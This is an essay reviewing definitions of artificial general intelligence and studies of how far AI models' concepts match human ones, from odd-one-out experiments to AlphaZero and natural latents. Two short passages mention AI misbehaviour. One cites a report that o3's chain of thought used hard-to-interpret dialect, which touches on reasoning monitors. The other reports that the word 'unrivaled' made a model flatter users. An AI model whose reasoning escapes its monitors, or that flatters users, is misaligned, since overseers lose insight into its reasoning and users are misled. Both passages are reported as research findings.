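Psychologists have studied general intelligence in people for over a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have largely debated it without drawing on that work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, is an exception. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones, such as induction and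 associative memory.

*A Definition of AGI* divides general intelligence into ten components, including reasoning, memory and perception, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. Each component contributes up to 10%, and a total of 100% signifies general intelligence. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The paper calls the profile of such models "jagged" because they do well on tasks that depend on knowledge but have serious weaknesses elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories.

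This unevenness makes the total sensitive to how one combines the scores. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten components. An ordinary average lets its strengths offset those zeros and gives 27%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) scores the same data with a range of averages that penalise imbalance, which lowers GPT-5's total to about 24%. The choice between these totals depends on whether general intelligence requires some competence in everything, which can't be determined from the test results.

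The theory behind the ten components describes how abilities vary among people, and a machine's abilities may vary differently. In people, wide knowledge and the ability to form new memories normally go together, because people acquire knowledge by remembering it. A language model can contain more facts than any adult knows and still retain nothing from yesterday's conversation. The framework scores knowledge and memory storage separately, so its scores show this gap. It could miss gaps between other abilities that researchers testing people have never had a reason to separate.

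It would also miss any ability that has no human counterpart. A deep-sea machine that senses electric fields and learns to find its way through unfamiliar caves, repair its own limbs and divide work with other machines might score close to zero on tests made for human eyes, ears and schooling. The score would correctly compare the machine with an educated adult, which is the definition's purpose, but it would be badly wrong as a measure of general intelligence, because the machine learns and reaches goals in many unfamiliar situations. The scale also stops at 100%, so a system with all ten human abilities and fifty others would score no higher than one with the ten alone.

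### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

Some critics object that an educated adult is not an example of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world. Walking feels easy to us because our ancestors depended on it, but it is difficult for machines, while chess is hard for us and easy for them. The paper's best-known example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. It says he is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

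In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded on X to earlier, similar claims by LeCun, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Hassabis argued that brains are "extremely general" because a brain, like a Turing machine, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He did not claim that human intelligence is universal.

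Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if a brain could compute anything given unlimited resources, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Both sides rely on standards that are poor measures of intelligence. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. A cheap laptop could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody considers it generally intelligent for that reason. People impress us by how much they can learn in one lifetime, with the memory they have.

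Goldfeder and colleagues use a standard that is too hard to meet. Suppose a system has to sort things into two groups using ten yes-or-no features. There are 1,024 possible combinations of features and 2^1,024 ways to sort them, a number with 309 digits. No finite system could learn more than a minute fraction of these, so by this standard a person, a goat and a thermostat are about equally narrow. People usually mean to compare systems that exist or that someone might build, and among those a person has an unusually wide range.

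The two sides could therefore agree on most of the facts. People can learn far more kinds of task than any other known animal, but far fewer than are logically possible. Whether to call that "general" is mostly a choice of word. The practical question is what AI researchers should measure. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they would measure by how quickly a system learns new tasks. A system with this property could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they can't do.

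They acknowledge that this resembles Chollet's definition, but they reject his advice to measure progress against human intelligence. Their own definition still depends on people. Half of it refers to what people can do, and the other half to what is useful, which they leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria, and both depend on what people want. The definition does improve on a purely human standard, because it can include the deep-sea machine if somebody has a use for it.

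Goldfeder and colleagues also dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as not feasible, because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. That would be a good objection to universal intelligence as a goal, but it is a poor objection to using it as a measure, which can still distinguish weaker agents from stronger ones even if none can reach the top. The measure's dependence on the reference machine is a more serious problem.

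### Strange intelligence and the single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel question the single number that most of these proposals produce. Many predictions about AI also depend on such a number. People picture progress as a line from narrow systems through the human level to superintelligence, and speak of intelligence growing exponentially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale to measure it on.

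They imagine someone trying to construct the scale by listing types of task, giving each a weight, testing a system on all of them and combining the results. The system might have an intelligence of 3.56 according to Model X, but some Model Y would always be about as plausible and give a very different figure. The same problem appears with only two environments, in the example of the agents in the maze and the harbour, and with ten abilities, in GPT-4's score of 27% or zero.

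A scale of general intelligence would be less arbitrary if one underlying capacity produced success at every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to treat it as the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Including vision in the scale would require deciding how much it counts, while leaving it out would exclude a large part of human thinking and of AI research.

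They propose instead that we expect AI to be strange, by which they mean that it works unlike human intelligence. A strange system can combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in a pattern no person has, and can mix insight with elementary mistakes even within one subject. A single number would therefore describe it poorly.

Agents can still be compared without a single scale. Suppose a third agent, C, scores 0.1 in both the maze and the harbour and ties with the others everywhere else. A and B both beat C whatever the weights, even though the order of A and B depends on them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Leike and Hutter's proof rules out such clear cases only if every computable environment counts, including those that reward foolish behaviour. Within a limited range of tasks, researchers can report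 a system's results on each one and say which comparisons hold when the weights change. They would lose little except the ability to announce that a machine had reached a certain level of intelligence.

### Human tasks without human concepts

Testers can decide separately whether to rely on people for the choice of tasks, the pass mark, the correct answers and the wording of the questions. Every test requires a choice of tasks, and people have good reasons to choose tasks that matter to them. A human pass mark is optional, because researchers can compare two machines' learning efficiency without testing a person. Human answers and wording are necessary only when the task is about what people mean or think.

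Keeping a goat alive through a drought is a task that people care about. An examiner could test the household machine on this task by putting it in an unfamiliar barn with an unfamiliar pump, then inspecting the trough and the goat after a week. The machine would have to find water, work the pump and notice if the goat fell ill. It could pass even if it classified the goat as a quantity of water. If the examiner instead asked it to list the water in the barn and graded its list against a person's, it could fail without harming the goat.

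Of the human standards in a test of general intelligence, the requirement to share human concepts is the easiest to remove. But an examiner who can't rely on shared words has to convey the goal by rewards or demonstrations, and Legg and Hutter warn that a failure could then mean either that the machine couldn't solve the task or that it never worked out what the task was. The examiner can reduce this ambiguity by first giving the machine easy versions with the same goal, and starting the real test only when it reliably pursues that goal.

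Other tasks, such as waiting tables or interpreting, require human concepts. If the household machine failed at these jobs after a fair chance to learn them, that would count against its range, just as failing to learn chess would. But these are only some of the tasks people care about, and a test made up entirely of them would measure how well a system understands people.

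## How far the concepts of present AI systems match human ones

A machine that waits tables needs to group things much as its customers do. Researchers have measured how closely AI systems match human concepts by comparing how models and people sort objects, and by checking whether models can use the concepts they define. They have also found some concepts and uses of words in models that people don't share. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have surpassed them, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mismatch to look for than to how large the mismatch is now.

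### Picking the odd one out

Suppose someone has to pick the odd one out from a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine. Most people would probably choose the fire engine, because the other two are fruit, but someone thinking about colour would choose the banana. Although one choice reveals little, millions of them show which properties a person or a model uses to compare things.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave this task to two models from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the 1,854 everyday objects, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs of them. Each model judged 4.7 million of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets. The researchers compared the models' choices with an existing set of judgements from 12,340 people.

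From each set of choices, Du and colleagues estimated 66 dimensions on which every object has a score. An almond, for example, scores high on a food dimension, and a satellite on electronics and flying dimensions. Many of the models' dimensions resembled human ones. 31 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. A simple program that used the dimensions to sort 1,112 of the objects into 18 familiar categories was right 83% of the time with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with the human ones.

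A correlation of 0.4 is a lenient standard, because two dimensions that just reach it share only 16% of their variation. More than half of GPT-3.5's dimensions still fell short of it. GPT-3.5 lacked the separate dimensions that people had for red, white and black, and for shapes such as tubes. But it made finer distinctions between kinds of thing, separating frozen treats from hot drinks and livestock from wild animals. Its choices about any one object depended on 3 to 8 dimensions, compared with 7 to 13 for people.

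GPT-3.5 was at a disadvantage because it judged from descriptions that often left out colour and texture. But Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across about 4,442 words. Models without sensory experience matched people on features that don't depend on sensing or moving, but not on those that do.

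A missing dimension doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. Du and colleagues suggest that a prompt drawing attention to a property such as redness can bring a model's choices closer to people's. GPT-3.5 may therefore have had the information that strawberries are red without using it to compare them with other things. Du and colleagues make the same point about people, who had no separate dimension for vegetables but can tell a vegetable from a nut.

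Du and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor of individual human choices would be right only about 67% of the time, because different people choose differently. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found almost the same limit. The concepts it derived from language models predicted human choices less accurately than this limit, so disagreement among people doesn't fully explain the prediction errors.

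There is less evidence on newer models. Du and colleagues also tried GPT-4, but the cost limited them to 2,171 triplets, on which the model still differed clearly from people. Researchers were still trying to close the gap in 2026, when *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* used a picture version of the task to compare a method for making models more human-like with a baseline.

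A model that matches people on one task may also fail to match them on another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared concepts estimated from three tasks: listing an object's features, judging similarity within triplets, and rating the similarity of pairs. The three tasks revealed much the same structure in people, but not in the language models of the time. Some of the models' results were still close to people's. Similarities based on the models' feature lists accounted for 89% of the variance in distances based on people's lists, and those based on the models' triplet judgements accounted for 69% of the variance in people's pair ratings.

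### Matching categories with a different structure

Two systems can sort things into the same groups and still have different concepts. Suppose a person and a machine both count robins, sparrows and penguins as birds, and both exclude bats. The person considers the robin a typical bird and the penguin an unusual one, while the machine does the opposite. If they learn that robins have caught a new disease, the person may infer that most other birds are at risk, but the machine may infer that the disease is limited to an unusual species. Both would get full marks on a test that only involved sorting animals, although a concept also consists of the inferences it supports.

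*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested both the groups and their internal structure. It compared the embeddings of more than 40 language models with three sets of human ratings from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The comparison required access to these numbers, so it could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

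First, a standard clustering program, k-means, divided the items into as many groups as people use. On a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human groups, the models averaged about 0.45 with the embeddings they start from, and about 0.55 at whichever stage of processing matched people best. Every model did better than chance.

Larger models did not reliably match human categories better. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate modern language models and assign each word a fixed list of numbers, scored almost as high as the best of the far newer systems. Human categories also appeared early in training. In OLMo-7B, agreement with them rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps,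 then improved only slowly. A system can evidently learn many human categories from patterns in text without much other ability.

The models matched human judgments of typicality only weakly. If a model's concept of a bird is organised like ours, its embedding for "robin" should be closer to "bird" than its embedding for "penguin" is. BERT's distances had a correlation of 0.38 with human typicality ratings, and most models of the type used in today's chatbots scored below 0.15. The stages of processing that separated the categories best also matched these ratings less well than the starting embeddings did.

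These results may underestimate how human-like the models' behaviour is, because Shani and colleagues measured distances between embeddings rather than asking the models which birds are typical. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on their own task. For Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images, similarities based on its choices had a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities, while those based on distances between its internal representations had a correlation of 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49.

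Shani and colleagues also asked how well people and models balance two aims of any set of categories. Large categories compress information, because there are fewer of them to keep track of, but they lose detail by treating different things alike. The researchers measured the balance with this formula, in which a lower score is better:

L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's category gives about which item it is. Identifying one of eight items takes three bits. If the items form two groups of four, knowing the group leaves four candidates, and identifying one of those takes two more bits, so the group supplied one bit. With four groups of two, it would supply two bits. D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, so it rises when a group contains very different things. The constant β is the weight given to D, which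 the researchers set to 1.

The models' groups scored better than the human categories however many groups the program formed. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour efficient compression, while people keep seemingly inefficient categories because these help with flexible reasoning. But the scoring formula measures distances between embeddings, and k-means forms groups that keep those distances small. Human categories also depend on how people use things and what they look like, so they were very unlikely to score better. The result shows that people don't group things in the way that keeps these distances smallest, but it is weak evidence about why.

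Models with a better balance were not clearly more capable. Shani and colleagues compared the models' L scores with their results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and two measures of correlation had opposite signs (−0.20 and 0.51).

### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually trust the pupil to recognise one. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who believes the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will make that mistake both in the definition and in every haiku they write, so a few questions are enough to reveal it.

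*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when a test designed for people can show that a language model has a concept. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible use of the concept as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a small set of questions that no person could answer correctly without having the correct interpretation. A language model might have an interpretation that no person would have, so it could answer the keystone questions correctly and still misjudge other uses of the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. If it occurs, passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that a model has the concept.

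Seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and they did so correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether examples fitted a concept, produce examples, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table shows how often four of the models made errors on concepts they had defined correctly. The last column comes from another experiment, in which a model produced an example or a counterexample and then had to say, in a separate conversation, whether it fitted the concept.

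| Model | Wrong classifications | Faulty examples | Faulty edits | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

The first and last columns show half the figures that Mancoridis and colleagues report. They doubled their error rates on questions with two possible answers, so that random guessing would score 1 on average. A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the results look worse. The post also halves the figures for examples and edits, but Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the classification scores in that experiment.

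The post's stronger objection is that nobody measured how often people make the same errors. Students memorise definitions and then fail to apply them, so a correct definition may not be reliable evidence of understanding even in people. The classification task for psychological biases used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts labelled which biases were present. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with the experts about some of these posts, though the post expresses doubt that they would be wrong 20–30% of the time.

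Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, but this only modestly improved their predictions of whether a model would answer ten further questions correctly. Their examples also include errors that would be surprising from a person. In one, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

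These errors could mean that a model has a different concept or that it uses the human one unreliably. The household machine has a different concept of water, and its definition of the word would probably fit its answers. GPT-4o gave the usual definition of the rhyme scheme and could apply it when checking a word but not when choosing one. It probably had at least part of the human concept but used it inconsistently.

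The last column of the table supports this explanation for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which contradicted their own examples almost a third of the time. No stable concept, however strange, would produce this result. In another experiment, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but then marked that answer as wrong. Claude had just used the ordinary concept of a cousin, so a foreign concept doesn't explain the error.

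DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to explain. It misclassified examples about as often as GPT-4o, but almost never disagreed with itself when classifying examples it had generated. It could be consistently applying a slightly different concept, or it could have the human concept but find its own examples easier than those the researchers chose. The error rate can't distinguish these explanations, because every error counts the same, so researchers would have to check whether the errors follow a rule, as those of the pupil with the eight-syllable line do.

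Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had some of the lowest rates of disagreement with their own examples. OpenAI's o3-mini disagreed with only about 1.5% of them. In a harder test, models wrote and answered new exam questions, then graded both their own answers and deliberately faulty ones. o3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent about a third of the time, so it may have been reliable only on easy cases. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their error rates may not hold for models from late 2026.

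### Chess concepts that people had to learn

GPT-4o shares many human concepts, which is unsurprising because it learned from human writing. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It plays far better than any person, so it may use concepts that people don't have.

AlphaZero has some human chess concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in its network and found many strong correspondences, although none of these concepts were there before training. AlphaZero is therefore not an example of a system without human concepts, but it is useful for finding out whether a system can also have concepts that people don't.

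*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looks for these extra concepts. It defines a concept as a concise unit of knowledge that helps with a task and that one agent can teach another. It assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a vector v.

To find such directions, they used the lines of play that AlphaZero considers before it moves. Suppose z⁺ is the network's activity at some point in the line it prefers, and z⁻ is its activity at the same point in a worse line. If the preferred line makes more use of a concept, then

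v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

should hold throughout. Many pairs of lines give many such conditions, and the researchers looked for a vector that met them while having as few non-zero entries as possible. They reversed the inequality for plans whose purpose is to avoid something, such as losing a piece.

The researchers then discarded concepts that failed either of two checks. First, a concept had to be teachable, meaning that another program without it improved after practising on positions that illustrated it. Second, it had to be new to people. To test this, they reconstructed each concept's vector from patterns in the network's activity during AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns during human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always reproduced its vector better. This check removed a further 27.1% of the concepts.

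A concept can pass the second check even if it is partly familiar. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Players already knew how to provoke pawn moves with a bishop, but combining this with a slow, strategic queen sacrifice was unusual. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

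Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

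All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52, and the fourth grandmaster gained only one puzzle. No comparison group practised on the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The second set may have been easier, or the players may have become better at guessing what a computer would do. The players' written comments are some evidence of real learning, because they explained the purpose of AlphaZero's moves and called some of its ideas "not natural". In the final round, the players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it for a more familiar one.

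The AlphaZero experiment shows that a system can be extremely skilled partly because of concepts that the best human players lacked, and suggests that people can learn some of these concepts. It doesn't show that general intelligence is possible without human concepts, because AlphaZero's ability is limited to board games. It supports only the much weaker claim that a system can be skilled without some human concepts.

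### Ordinary words with an unusual effect

Schut and colleagues used chess positions to teach concepts that had no names. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing names instead. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that communicating about them requires new words. These words would express both human concepts that people want to teach machines and machine concepts that people need to learn.

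Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) put this into practice in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, and trained only the embeddings of those words. To teach it a word for single-sentence answers, for example, they showed it questions that ended with a request for such an answer, each followed by a one-sentence answer. They used 2,100 training examples for each word, based on 700 questions.

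In a test on 100 new questions, seven such words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, although the word for long answers closed only 36%.

They then asked the model what the new words meant, which it had never learned to explain. It gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. This seemed odd, so the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to some questions. The model's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, it named three ingredients and added "Repeat." "Lack" also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the typical answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

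Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to brevity but that has the same effect on a model. Another example is "unrivaled", since asking Gemma for an unrivaled answer made it flatter the user. This closed about a quarter of the gap between its usual manner and the flattering examples. Most synonyms had less effect than the trained words. On average, the first synonym the model produced closed 25% of the gap and the best one closed 39%.

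Some of the synonyms may also reflect how the training began, because the researchers started each new word from the embedding of an existing word, which they chose to be neutral. In two cases, the synonyms fit the starting word better than the behaviour the new word produced. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word that made the model overuse "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap.

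The "lack" result is more interesting, because that word had a large effect in two models. But it is limited evidence that their concept of lack differs from the human one. The phrase "a lack answer" isn't ordinary English, and a person responding to it might also guess that something should be missing and keep the answer short. The researchers relied on their own sense of what people would find odd and didn't test it on anyone. Both models may also use "lack" normally in a sentence such as "the goat suffers from a lack of water". The experiment does show that a familiar word can affect a model in a way its users wouldn't predict.

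Something similar can happen when a model writes out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reports that evaluators found OpenAI's o3 using unusual terms in non-standard ways, a kind of dialect that can be hard to interpret. This observation of one model doesn't establish how common such usage is, or whether it reflects unfamiliar concepts rather than, for example, abbreviation.

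### Human concepts compared with general ability

The table arranges these cases by how far each system shares human concepts and how general its ability is. Both are matters of degree, so the table simplifies them. It includes the household machine to show where it would belong if it existed.

| | General ability | Little general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly human concepts | People; recent language models, on the view that they are generally intelligent | Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT, which group many words as people do; Turney's word-counting program |
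| Important concepts that people lack, or few human ones | No uncontested example; the household machine is imaginary | AlphaZero, although it also has many human chess concepts |

People could dispute where language models belong in the table. The lower left cell is for systems with general ability but without fully human concepts. Language models share many human categories, and some of their errors come from using human concepts unreliably, which counts against moving them there. Someone who emphasises their odd errors and weak match with human typicality might still do so. Someone else might deny that their ability is general and move them to the right-hand column.

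The lack of a clear example in the lower left cell is only weak evidence that a system can't have general intelligence without human concepts. The AI systems with the widest range of abilities learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which would have given them many human concepts whether or not they needed them. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but only to play board games. Nobody has yet built a system with a similarly wide range of abilities without using human data, so we can't tell from these cases whether such a system would develop human concepts anyway.

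## Whether any general intelligence would arrive at human concepts

If every general intelligence ended up with human concepts, confusing general intelligence with having human concepts would do little harm. A machine with a strange concept of water would be unintelligent or still have more to learn, and its odd answers would be fair evidence of that. Existing systems can't settle whether every general intelligence would converge on human concepts, so the case for convergence rests on arguments about what any mind would need, a theorem about translation, and experiments that compare neural networks.

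### Minsky's aliens

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) predicted that people and aliens could converse, provided the aliens wanted to, because both would think in similar ways. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He argued that a mind under these limits needs symbols for objects, causes and goals, and a way to remember procedures that have worked.

He argues that dividing scenes into objects lets a mind learn from memory. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a mind that stored whole scenes would never see the same thing twice and could learn nothing from the past. If it divides scenes into objects instead, it can recognise a goat in a barn it has never visited. Thinking in terms of causes helps in a similar way, because it lets a mind attend only to the few features that affect an outcome.

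Minsky argued that some ideas have no close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the few thousand simplest programs for a Turing machine. Many stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one longer. That is a form of counting, so Minsky concluded that a mind searching through simple processes will find arithmetic long before it finds an alternative. He also argued that arithmetic can't be changed slightly. If someone removes the number 4 and makes 2 + 2 equal 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once the system is consistent again, only the names of the numbers have changed.

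Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He worked out only the case of arithmetic and suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals were similar. He also allowed that the arguments might apply only to minds at a fairly early stage, when they still have to survive and control their surroundings. The experiment depends on which programs count as simple, a choice that also affects Legg and Hutter's measure. Counting would probably be simple on any machine not designed to make it hard, but nobody has shown this for "object", let alone "water".

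Minsky may have been right about all these ideas, but they are very general. The household machine and its visitor could share the concepts of number, thing, cause and goal and still disagree about whether the kitchen contains three litres of water or ninety.

### Many readings of one temperature

The AI researcher John Wentworth proposes a broader idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. A kettle contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few facts about it, such as how hot and how full it is. Wentworth conjectures that many different minds will learn the same short summaries, because the world determines what those summaries are. He also conjectures that many everyday human concepts are such summaries. The hypothesis is empirical, and it could hold for some concepts, such as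 "hot", but not for others, such as "polite".

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a narrower result about when one system's concepts must be recoverable from another's. Suppose a heater keeps a tank at a whole number of degrees, and a thousand thermometers hang in the tank, each with its own random error of about one degree. Let X₁ be the first 500 readings and X₂ the other 500. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each predict the readings and explain them using a latent variable, which is something the system doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is the temperature.

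The theorem involves three conditions:

- Alice and Bob agree on the observables, which means that they assign the same probability to every possible set of readings.
- Each system's latent accounts for the whole connection between the two batches. Once Alice knows Λ, the first batch tells her nothing more about the second: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.
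- Either batch is enough to work out Alice's latent: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). They call this redundancy.

The temperature satisfies mediation because the thermometers' errors are independent. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single reading rounds to the wrong degree about 62% of the time, but the average of 500 readings is typically off by only 0.045 degrees, so it almost always rounds to the right degree. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

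According to the theorem, when the first two conditions hold, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant. The temperature is present in both batches, and Bob's latent has to account for everything they share, so it has to contain the temperature in some form, though he may think in terms of the heater's dial or the speed of molecules. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could also use the first batch, X₁, as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be calculable from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone.

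The result still holds when there are small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The first batch usually predicts the more common side in the second, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

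Translation between two systems' latents may work in only one direction. If Alice's latent is the temperature and Bob's also includes the colour of a lamp on the heater, Alice can't recover the colour from the temperature. But if both systems use natural latents for the same readings, each latent determines the other.

The theorem gives only limited support to convergence. Many sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if there is a quantity that each observation determines on its own, and the observations are independent once that quantity is known. The systems must also predict the same observables, so the theorem doesn't apply to what only the buoy can sense.

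Bob may also lack Alice's concept even though his latent determines hers. He could keep all 500 readings and never average them. The temperature could be calculated from them, but he would not group things by temperature or draw inferences from it. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that explain how the observations are connected. This is plausible, but they present it as an intuition, without proof.

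### Networks trained on pictures and on text

Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts converge in practice, and part of their evidence comes from neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They argued that this happens because few internal representations are good enough for many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

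Huh and colleagues compared vision and language networks using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, called its neighbours. They found the ten neighbours of its caption in a language network the same way, and counted how many matched. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

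Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measure it. Networks that represent each item with more numbers can look alike by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to see what scores unrelated pairs would get, took a threshold τ that shuffled pairs rarely exceed, and rescaled each score s:

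calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.07. After this correction, measures that compare the arrangement of all the items showed no systematic rise as models grew. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one such measure, linear CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for the count of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are, and that this refines the original hypothesis without refuting it.

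*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car because there is nothing closer. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision network might be a car in the same pose, while in a language network it might be a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The trend towards closer agreement in stronger language models also levelled off when the researchers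 measured strength with reasoning tests, though it partly continued on two older language tests.

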